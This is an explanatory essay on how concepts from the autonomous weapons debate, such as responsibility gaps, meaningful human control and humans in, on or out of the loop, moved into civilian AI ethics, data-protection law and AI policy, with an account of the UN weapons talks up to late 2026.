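# What AI ethics and governance took from the debate on autonomous weapons

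## The weapons debate and the ideas that came out of it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots". Since the mid-2000s, philosophers, lawyers, soldiers and diplomats have argued over whether states should build them and who would be responsible for the deaths they cause.

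Writers on self-driving cars, diagnostic software, public administration and AI policy now use much of the vocabulary of the weapons debate. Five ideas matter most here. A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed, because nobody had enough control or foresight. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people control an autonomous system more than nominally. A human in the loop is a person who must approve each action before the machine takes it. The right to a human decision is the claim that certain choices about people should never be left to a machine. The AI arms race is a picture of states or companies competing to build AI as rival powers once competed to build battleships. Writers on AI often trace all five ideas to the weapons debate, but some of the ideas did not originate there.

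### What the weapon does

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a good example because the US Navy has mounted it on ships since 1980 and it is not very controversial. It defends a ship against incoming missiles, which can arrive too fast for a crew to deal with one by one. In automatic mode, the radar searches the sky around the ship, and a computer checks whether each object's course and speed match those of an approaching threat. If so, the gun fires. The radar then tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim. The crew choose when to switch this mode on and can switch it off, but they do not choose which objects it fires at.

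"Selecting" a target means deciding which of the objects the sensors detect to attack, and "engaging" it means using force against it. Someone who flies an armed drone by remote control may do both. With an ordinary homing missile, a person selects the target and the missile only has to reach it. The people behind a Phalanx write a description of what counts as a target, and the machine selects an incoming missile by matching objects to that description.

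The operator may therefore not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as Anews notes in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). This does little harm on a ship in open water, since few things other than missiles fly at a warship at that speed. It could do great harm in a town, where the objects that fit the target description may include a school bus.

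None of this requires artificial intelligence. The Phalanx ran on fixed rules long before machine learning was useful to navies. AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, as Anews also notes, but the older worry was about letting software of any kind choose targets. That is one reason people with no interest in weapons could adopt the ideas so easily.

### The debate from 2007 to the Geneva talks

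In 2007 the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow published "Killer Robots" in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, arguing that using autonomous weapons would be wrong because nobody could justly bear responsibility for a war crime one of them committed. In the same years the American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the opposite case, that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do because they feel neither fear nor anger. For a while the debate was mostly among academics.

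On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published "Losing Humanity", a report that called for an international treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had them. Two days later the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". Officials had been drafting the directive for some time, so it was almost certainly not a reply to the report, but the two documents set the terms of the debate for years.

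The directive required designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not specify what level was appropriate. It neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human to approve every strike, though people have often misread it in one of these ways. Senior officials had to review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden attack, such as the Phalanx, were exempt from this review if they did not select people as targets. The department revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system by what the weapon can do after activation, and most writers now use a similar definition.

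In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The same month Article 36, a small British organisation, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, a phrase diplomats were soon using. The organisation takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to check new weapons against international law.

States met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states agreed in late 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and in 2016 they set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts. The group has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the states instructed the group to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an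 instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

### Where the talks stand after 2026

The group finished that job on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. Its report contains a definition of these weapons, an affirmation that international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war, including the protection of civilians) applies to them, a requirement of human control and judgement, and measures on risk and accountability.

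The definition took years, and some details are still unsettled. An earlier version, in the running draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) from the expert group known as the GGE on LAWS, described weapons and components that were "functionally integrated". It also usefully clarified that a system still counts as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of the target. Under that version, a weapon like the Phalanx could not be excluded merely because people wrote its criteria.

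The September version covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the new wording is less precise than it appears. If an army links many sensors, analysis programs and weapons in one network, the sensor that spots the target, the program that confirms it and the weapon that fires may change from one attack to the next, so it won't always be possible to say in advance what "the system" consists of. And because the definition depends on what a combination can do, it might cover equipment that is not a weapon but could feed data into an attack. The group's chair maintained that the new words meant the same as the old ones, but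 Sari's doubt seems better founded, at least for networks. Read literally, the words about loss of life might also exclude a gun that only shoots down missiles with nobody on board.

The delegations reached consensus partly by removing language from the text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that deleted references to design and development, narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law, and struck out ethical considerations. The delegations also dropped the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Only weeks earlier, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, had singled out the clause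 on those four properties as essential. Explainability and traceability are common terms in civilian AI policy, but evidently not all the states that sign civilian AI principles containing them were willing to accept them in a text about weapons.

The draft also lacked two rules that the Red Cross wanted added when it commented: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon.

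The next decision fell to the convention's review conference, which meets every five years. Support for treaty negotiations had been growing. After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in a committee of the UN General Assembly on 29 October. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days in each of two years, with a draft by 2028.

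Neither survived, because the convention works by consensus and one determined government can block any decision. The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a mandate for two more years of expert work. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss radio and television, the conference president said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop". An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), gives the word as "elaborate"; the difference may come from translation. In 2028 the experts are to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, and a binding protocol remains possible.

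States disagree over whether autonomous weapons need new binding rules. Russia's delegate said at a preparatory meeting in September that existing law already covers these weapons, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The US Directive 3000.09 is one such guideline. Austria's delegate warned at the same preparatory meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing, but two months later the conference agreed to more or less such a mandate.

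Meanwhile, activists say that some forces have already used drones able to strike on their own, though not widely. Public information often does not show how much a human was involved in a given attack. After thirteen years of diplomacy, the debate that made "human control" a slogan has produced a consensus text on it but no binding rule. People who apply the phrase to AI in hospitals or on roads are using a term that states have not finished defining.

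### The people who worked on both

Ideas moved partly because the same people wrote about weapons and about civilian machines.

- Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, co-founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009 and later wrote on the ethics of driverless cars and of AI in medicine.
- Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, wrote on who should pay for the harm that autonomous weapons do before co-writing "Humans in the Loop" (2023), a study of how civilian law places people inside automated decisions.
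- Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, both then philosophers at Delft University of Technology, published an account of meaningful human control in 2018 that started from weapons and that colleagues at Delft went on to apply to automated driving.
- Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09 and has since written books on autonomous weapons and on the international competition over AI.
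- The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015 and another in 2023 that asked laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments.

The overlap makes borrowing likely but does not prove it in any single case. Sparrow could write about cars without drawing on his work on weapons, and many engineers and civil servants who talk about humans in the loop have never read the Geneva papers.

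### Three ways an idea can be related to the weapons debate

Some ideas may have originated in the weapons debate and then spread to other fields. Meaningful human control is the clearest candidate, given Article 36's 2013 paper and the work on cars a few years later. Ideas that spread this way should be checked for what they lost in the move. War has a chain of command, a body of law about whom one may kill, and an enemy who tries to fool the machine, whereas a hospital has a different hierarchy, no enemy, and patients who have usually consented to treatment. A requirement written for one setting can therefore carry assumptions that fail in the other.

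Or the weapons debate may only have made an older idea prominent. Scholars of international relations, for example, were studying arms races many decades before anyone spoke of an AI arms race. Readers who first meet such an idea in the weapons debate may mistake features specific to weapons for part of the idea itself.

The remaining possibility is that civilian lawyers or engineers developed an idea independently and described it in similar words. The European Union's 1995 data-protection directive, for example, gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, more than a decade before Sparrow's article. When a civilian rule developed independently, similar wording alone does not make an argument about weapons support it, and a failure in a missile battery is not by itself evidence against it.

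An idea can have a mixed history. Someone may coin it in computer science, a philosopher of war may sharpen it, and a writer on cars may adopt the sharpened version. The date an idea first appeared is therefore not enough to settle whether civilian writers took it from the weapons debate. For each of the five ideas, it also matters whom those writers cite and whether the idea still requires the same thing when applied to a car or hospital software.

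## In, on and out of the loop

The human in the loop has the most complicated history of the five ideas. Engineers were using the phrase in the 1960s, and French law restricted automated decisions about people in 1978, long before anyone campaigned against autonomous weapons. The weapons debate popularised the distinction between humans in, on and out of the loop. That distinction has since spread through civilian AI policy, where "the loop" often means something else.

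### The engineers' loop

A control loop is a repeated cycle of measurement and correction. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with the one someone has chosen, turns the heating on or off to reduce the difference, and measures again. Early pilots did the same for their aircraft, which became unstable without correction.

In *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, written for NASA, Pedelty (1965) divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Pedelty explained that engineers usually automated a task in steps. They built a system that a person could operate, worked out what the person did to control it, and designed machinery to do the same. If the machinery was precise and reliable enough, they removed the person. Otherwise the person stayed, with less tedious work to do. On this account, a human was in the loop mostly because engineers had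 not yet fully automated the task.

Another NASA report, Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a volume subtitled "Man in the Loop", expressed the pilot as an equation. When a pilot tries to cancel an error on a display, the response is approximately

Y = K · e^(−jωτ) · (T_L·jω + 1) / [(T_I·jω + 1)(T_n·jω + 1)]

Here ω is how quickly the error fluctuates and j is the square root of −1. K is how strongly the pilot reacts, and τ is the delay before any reaction, normally 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. T_L is how far the pilot anticipates, T_I is how much the pilot smooths the error out, and T_n is how sluggish the muscles are. Pilots adjust K, T_L and T_I to suit the aircraft without thinking, but this can take 15 to 30 seconds, which Smith warned could be catastrophic in an emergency.

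Smith was less sure what the pilot's job should be. By convention a person on board has command, which requires enough information to judge the situation and a way to interrupt the automatic controls. A pilot who may have to take over must also have been monitoring all along. Much the same conditions came up later in the debate over autonomous weapons, though probably nobody took them from Smith.

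Designers of simulators use the phrase differently. In human-in-the-loop simulation, as ACM SIGSIM's *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation* describes it, a live person operates a model of an aircraft or a control centre, either for training or to test how people perform with a new system. In human performance research, Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-loop performance problems and the use of intermediate levels of automation* (1997) classed supervising and monitoring an automated system as forms of out-of-the-loop performance, whereas a weapons specialist would say the supervisor was on the loop.

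### The three positions

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) contains the definitions that many later writers repeat:

- With a human in the loop, a robotic weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command.
- With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself while an operator watches and can override it.
- With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction.

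Human Rights Watch noted that people often sort robotic weapons by whether humans are in, on or out of the loop, and it quoted a US Air Force forecast that humans would increasingly be "on the loop". So the campaigners adopted a vocabulary that the armed forces already used and had very likely got from engineers.

The report also counted a weapon as fully autonomous, even with an operator watching, if supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. People who repeat the definitions often leave out this qualification. The phrase "in the loop" was already affecting how people read other texts. Human Rights Watch (2013) took Directive 3000.09 to require a human "in the loop" for lethal force, though the directive has no such requirement.

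Officials have since used the three positions to announce changes of policy. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, collects examples. In 2020 the general in charge of North American air defence told senators that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, because decisions would otherwise be too slow. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief said he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. The same year a White House framework barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

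### Europe's older rule

European law came to require a human decision-maker by another route. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, the right to a human decision first appeared in a French data-protection law of 1978. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *France*, overstates that law by describing it as an unconditional ban on automated decisions. It dealt with decisions that judge a person's conduct. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile at all, but public bodies and companies could use one as long as it was not their only basis.

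Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive turned the French restriction into an individual right. People could refuse to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them if it rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate traits such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive, keeps the word "solely" but drops the requirement that the processing evaluate the person. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if legislation authorises them. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

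Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by paying someone to click "approve". In 2018 the European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidance on the article. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, so someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data. If the involvement is a token gesture, the decision is still solely automated. The campaign group Article 36 had used "meaningful" about human control of weapons five years earlier, but the guidance interprets a rule that goes back forty years.

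The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the legal texts of 1978, 1995 and 2016. Jones (2017) applied it to them in *The right to a human in the loop*, which compares Europe with the United States. In her account, European law gave people a right to a human in the loop to protect their dignity, while American law encouraged full automation because computers seemed fair and objective. If she is right, the civilian rule came from a view about how institutions may treat people, with the machine's reliability a secondary concern. Other writers now use the phrase for the law too. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* treats Article 22 as in effect a mandate for human-in-the-loop automation.

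### What the loop became in AI policy

In April 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission combined the military vocabulary with the European concern with human decisions in its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The group described three arrangements. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, though the group thought this was often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene during the design of the system and monitor its operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social effects, and can decide not to use it.

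The second definition differs greatly from the military one. An operator on the loop of a weapon can stop an attack under way, whereas under the expert group's definition, much of a person's influence may come before the system has made any decision.

Companies and legislators took up the language too. IBM, quoted by DiNapoli, says that human-in-the-loop approaches help ensure a person is accountable for what an AI system does. The legal scholar Ben Green compiled more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) observes that lawmakers feel the strongest urge to require a human where the stakes are highest, which puzzles her because she thinks the evidence for automation is often good in those fields.

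These policies concern different loops. In the weapons debate, the loop is normally one attack. Before it, people have chosen the objective, gathered intelligence and decided where to send the weapon, so someone "out of the loop" may still have made many of the important choices. In civilian use, the loop may be one decision, such as whether to grant a loan, or a continuous stream of decisions, such as which posts a social network removes, where a person can check only a sample. Machine-learning engineers also speak of a human in the loop when people label examples or rank answers to train a model. Those people influence the model's later decisions but see none of them.

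### The narrow definition and its critics

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define a human in the loop as an individual involved in "a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm". This definition also covers most people whom others would describe as on the loop. The person does not have to be useful, so a clerk who approves everything is in the loop. The three lawyers chose this definition because, in their view, it matches how legislators tend to think, though they also call it misleading.

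The distinction between in, on and out of the loop leaves out most of the people who matter, including the engineers who choose the training data and set the thresholds, the managers who decide to buy the system, and the inspectors who study what went wrong. Jones similarly writes that humans will always be in the loop somewhere.

Another reason is that the answer depends on how one defines the task. If a lift's task is only to move between floors, nobody has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. DiNapoli finds the same problem with the Air Force's planned "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that takes direction from a human pilot nearby. If the pilot orders it to attack and it works out how, one could say the pilot is on the loop, but a former NATO secretary general has described a human who only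 gives the initial order as out of the loop.

Crootof and colleagues think the narrow view also produces bad rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for instance, focused on selecting and attacking targets. That leaves out people who build or use software that recommends targets, even though a recommendation can lead to a death. Data protection has a similar gap, because Article 22 applies to the final choice, and a program may score thousands of people before a human makes it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

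Developers can even avoid regulation by adding a person. In the United States, software that advises doctors is generally exempt from review as a medical device if the doctor can independently check the basis for its advice. The developers of Sepsis Watch, a Duke University system that warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, worked with officials to make sure the system counted as advisory software. The rule may be sensible, but it gives developers a reason to keep a doctor involved whether or not the doctor has time to check anything.

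One argument for keeping the narrow definition is that if everyone who influences a system is in its loop, every system has a human in the loop and the term distinguishes nothing. A person refused a loan also has good reason to ask whether anyone considered that particular refusal. Crootof and colleagues largely accept this, since they use the narrow definition themselves, but they object that legislators stop there without saying which of nine possible jobs the human is supposed to do. Adam-Prassl (2026) is harsher, concluding in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right has failed on all counts. He proposes involving people before, after and above the loop as well.

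### A missile battery and a benefits office

Imagine a battery that shoots down rockets fired at a town.

- *In the loop.* The radar detects a rocket, and the computer recommends launching an interceptor. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome has to decide almost at once. If she does nothing, the battery holds its fire and the rocket may land on the town.
- *On the loop.* The computer launches unless the operator stops it. With C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, she has about half a second to override, according to the military writer Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quotes. If she does nothing, the battery fires, perhaps at a friendly aircraft that the computer has misidentified.
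- *Out of the loop.* The battery fires with nobody at the console. An officer decided earlier where to put it, which airspace it should cover and when to switch it on.

The operator has the same screen and about the same amount of time whether she is in or on the loop. She may overrule the computer in both positions, but Singer doubts that many operators would challenge what they take to be its better judgment. The positions differ mainly in what happens if she hesitates: the system holds fire if she is in the loop and fires if she is on it. The officer may have more control than the operator, because he had days to study flight schedules and the authority to leave the battery off.

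In a hypothetical welfare office, a program compares claims against tax and housing records and gives each claim a fraud score. The Netherlands did use a system called SyRI to detect welfare fraud and discontinued it after six years, according to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*.

- *In the loop.* A caseworker must approve each decision to stop a payment. She has forty cases to clear in a morning, sees the score but not the record that raised it, and must justify herself in writing whenever she disagrees. If she does nothing, the payments continue.
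- *On the loop.* The program stops payments itself. A supervisor can restore them but usually learns of a mistake only when a claimant complains. If nobody complains, a family may go without money for months.
- *Out of the loop.* The program stops payments and no official reviews them. Someone still chose the threshold, and so settled thousands of cases at once.

The caseworker has more time than the missile operator, who must decide while the rocket is in flight. She could have much more, since only the office's staffing limits her time. She could also get the information she lacks by telephoning the claimant to ask about the mismatch. Her authority is the weakest of the three, because agreeing with the score takes one click and disagreeing takes half an hour.

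The office with a supervisor on the loop is probably making solely automated decisions under Article 22, because payments stop before anyone has considered the case. National law may permit this with safeguards. The office with a caseworker in the loop falls outside the rule only if her review is meaningful, which is doubtful when she cannot see why the score is high. If the program only chose whom to investigate, much would depend on how heavily the investigators relied on it.

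## The responsibility gap argument

The responsibility gap argument holds that when an automated system causes harm, sometimes nobody is to blame. The harm might be an unattended missile battery shooting down an airliner, or a program wrongly cutting off a family's benefits. The article that introduced the phrase discussed lifts, a cancer test and a robot dog, though many readers first meet the argument in discussions of killer robots.

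### Matthias and the operating manual

Andreas Matthias coined the term in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. The paper starts from the principle that a person is responsible for something only if she had control over it, which means she knew the relevant facts and was free to choose between different actions.

With an ordinary machine, he argues, the maker passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine does in normal use, so the operator can decide how to use it. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results; otherwise, the maker is. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house with one is responsible unless the candle exploded.

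Sometimes nobody is responsible for an accident, and society shares the cost, as it often does through taxes and insurance. Matthias imagines a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole.

A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules while in use. Matthias describes a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, the control software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and to stop when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how it works. Nobody can write a manual listing everything such a machine will do, so the maker can't hand control to the operator. The maker loses control too, since the lifts' behaviour now depends partly on the people who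 ride in them.

Matthias works through four examples:

- *A Mars vehicle that learns.* It stores pictures of the ground with a note of how hard each stretch was to cross, and picks its route accordingly. It falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused this, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle gathered its data after landing.
- *An adaptive lift.* It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have predicted this delay.
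- *A lung-cancer classifier.* It examines biopsy images in places with no experienced pathologist. The programmers made sure that it almost never misses a cancer, at the price of more false alarms, and it wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient.
- *A robot pet.* It discovers that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a child.

Matthias's robot pet example suits his argument better than his cancer example. The cancer case doesn't depend on the classifier changing after delivery. The programmers chose which kind of error to prefer, and Matthias says in a footnote that society has decided to accept the risk. Nobody told the robot pet to gallop, although a company selling a learning robot to families could presumably have limited its speed.

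In another footnote, Matthias considers the obvious remedy of having a human expert check every diagnosis. He replies that the classifier is meant for places without an expert, and that if every machine could have one, nobody would need the machine. This is a good reply for a remote clinic, but a much weaker one for a hospital where a pathologist is present and the software gives a second opinion.

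Weapons hardly appear in the article. Matthias mentions missile targeting systems once, in a list that also includes space vehicles and electronic pets.

### Sparrow's argument about weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial if an uncrewed aircraft run by an advanced AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and that the aircraft had what an observer would call reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

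Later writers tend to treat Sparrow's argument as an application of Matthias's. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), for example, describes Sparrow as having extended the earlier argument to lethal weapons. But Sparrow's notes don't cite Matthias, and they show that he was already emailing the manager of a US Army robotics programme in April 2002. He may have seen Matthias's article, since he had one in the same 2004 journal volume, but he probably arrived at the problem by himself.

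His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to use a means of war that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. Some future weapons will choose targets partly on the basis of what they have learned, so neither their programming nor their orders will settle the choice.
3. Programmers who were not negligent are not responsible for choices they could neither predict nor control.
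4. The officer who sent the weapon is not responsible either, because he did not control its choices.
5. Nor is the weapon, because only something that can suffer can undergo punishment, and responsibility makes no sense where punishment is inconceivable.
6. Such weapons will therefore typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause.
7. So it is wrong to use them.

The claims about programmers and officers resemble what Matthias wrote about makers and operators. Sparrow's main addition is the opening premise. He thinks that killing an enemy when nobody can answer for the death treats him like vermin, and that his relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why he died. There is also a practical reason for the premise, since courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them. Sparrow places the requirement in *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory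 about conduct in war. The requirement is a moral claim about what the laws of war presuppose, and he cites no treaty that states it. He also allows for accidents, so the premise condemns only weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible.

The argument is narrower than people often suppose. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of his day were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and he would presumably say the same of the Phalanx gun.

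He also considers having a human approve every attack, and agrees that this would avoid the problem for a while. But he expects armies to give it up, because human decisions will be too slow for air combat and an enemy can jam the link to the operator. Speed is a problem outside war too. Matthias argues that no human could supervise a nuclear power plant's computer, or the controls of the sixteen lifts in his example, in real time. But a pathologist can usually take another minute to decide, and doesn't face enemy jamming.

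The weakest premise is probably that the commanding officer cannot fairly be held responsible. Armed forces say that an officer who orders an attack accepts the risk that the weapon will go wrong, as he does with artillery. Sparrow replies that a weapon that chooses its own targets is more than an inaccurate gun, and that it would be unfair to punish the officer for its choices. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear full responsibility. Writers on civilian machines later raised a similar worry with the term "moral crumple zone", for an operator who takes the blame for a system he hardly controlled.

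In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use Sparrow's comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around Uganda and armed them, and Simpson and Müller hold that Kony and his adult lieutenants were clearly responsible for what the children did. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is at least negligent. They are surely right about Kony, but he wanted the killings. An officer who sends out a well-tested weapon that makes fewer mistakes than his own soldiers is not obviously negligent, so the comparison doesn't settle every case.

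The argument was still influential. Simpson and Müller note that Human Rights Watch credited it in its 2012 report, and that versions of it were generally the central moral case against killer robots. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow himself later turned to a new account of what is wrong with these weapons, because he found that none of the criticisms he had surveyed ruled out using them in limited roles against certain kinds of target.

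### The premise that belongs to war

Matthias and Sparrow identify much the same responsibility gap, but Matthias wants moral practice and the law to adapt to it, whereas Sparrow wants autonomous weapons kept out of use. Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines is "not a realistic option" because traffic control, planetary exploration and automated diagnosis are too complicated for fixed rules, and he doubts that most citizens would accept leaving such tasks undone.

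Sparrow's argument depends on a premise about war. Civilian life has no general rule that an activity is impermissible unless someone is to blame for every accident. Simpson and Müller give the example of a sound bridge that collapses after rain so heavy that it comes only once in three hundred years. If the engineers built it to a reasonable standard, the deaths are nobody's fault, and a stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere. People don't stop building bridges because such deaths are possible. Matthias accepts blameless accidents too, as his example of the Mars technician shows.

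He might reply that a bridge doesn't rewrite its own design. But unpredictability in individual cases is common. Simpson and Müller discuss the malaria drug mefloquine, which makes some patients hallucinate. Nobody can predict which patients will, but regulators can decide what rate is acceptable, test whether the drug stays within it, and withdraw it if it doesn't. Matthias rejects statistical prediction in a footnote because it can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. Drug companies don't offer that guarantee either, so it is hard to see why lift makers should have to.

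There are reasons for a stricter rule in war. Weapons, unlike cars, are meant to kill. Soldiers also have a permission to kill that hardly anyone else has, and it makes sense to attach conditions to it. Even so, Simpson and Müller reject the premise for war as well. They judge a weapon by whether it distributes risk fairly, and argue that a well-regulated one could do so even if nobody were to blame for some of its mistakes.

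The premise may partly apply to public administration. If a welfare office stops a payment, it has chosen to impose the loss, so the loss resembles an attack more than an accident. The claimant can reasonably insist that somebody take responsibility for the decision. But she mostly needs an official who can explain and reverse it, whether or not that official deserves blame.

### How much a gap matters

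Even if responsibility gaps are no reason for a ban, they could still be bad. In 2022 the philosopher Peter Königs granted that such gaps may arise but saw little reason to worry about them. Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) sets out and attacks his position. Königs argues that if carelessness or malice led to the harm, whoever was careless or malicious is to blame, however autonomous the machine. A gap can arise only when everyone took proper care. He therefore rejects the fear that gaps would remove the pressure on companies to prevent harm.

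Champagne has two objections. One is that Königs contradicts himself. Champagne argues that a responsibility gap is by definition a problem, as a calamity is, so nobody can coherently admit that gaps exist and be indifferent to them. Königs anticipated this objection and replied that if the definition includes being a problem, he denies that responsibility gaps exist. That reply seems sufficient, because no definition can show that a blameless lift failure is worse than a blameless bridge collapse.

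Champagne's other objection is that people usually infer a maker's carelessness from the harm its product did. If a machine really chooses for itself, he argues, nothing links the harm to what the maker did, and the charge of negligence fails. This objection is more serious, but it depends on a very strong notion of autonomy, close to free will. A company that skipped its tests was careless whatever its robot later did, and investigators can check whether the tests were done.

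Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, doubt that lack of control creates a responsibility gap. A driver who knows she has epilepsy loses control of her car during a seizure and injures a cyclist. She had no control at that moment, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and chose to drive. They think the same is true of a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon, since civilian deaths are a foreseeable kind of accident even if nobody can foresee which civilians will die. They admit that a gap remains possible where the consequences are unforeseeable. This seems the best reply to Matthias, although it works better for a commander than for the parents who bought a robot dog.

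Lauwaert and Oimann add that a responsibility gap might not be a moral disaster. A programmer can often stop an error from recurring without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a victim even if there is no culprit. The point about fixing errors is a good one, but a funeral doesn't tell the relatives why the victim died, which is part of what Sparrow says they are owed.

Other philosophers take responsibility gaps more seriously. Nyholm, Lang and a colleague, writing about opaque medical AI, argue that unaddressed gaps create serious moral problems, and that the people involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility even where they are not strictly to blame.

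### AI agents

Since 2025, several papers have applied the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) follows Matthias closely, arguing that it is hard to blame any one of the users, developers and deployers because none of them has complete control over what an agent does. But blame doesn't require complete control. Employers don't have it over their staff, and they are still to blame if they give a reckless employee the keys to the safe.

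*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the problem that an AI agent may have no operator at all. For example, people who rely on an agent to settle disputes could keep using it after its owner has died. Matthias's lift had a maker and an operator, and the question was whether either had enough control. For ownerless agents, the law could fill much of the gap by requiring every agent to have a registered owner.

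The law cannot fill the gap by blaming the AI system. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, treats every AI system as an object. This works well for predictable harms. A dog's owner is liable for a bite because owners know that dogs bite. It works less well as systems become harder to predict. That strains the rules about who pays, but a legislature can change those rules without deciding who deserves blame.

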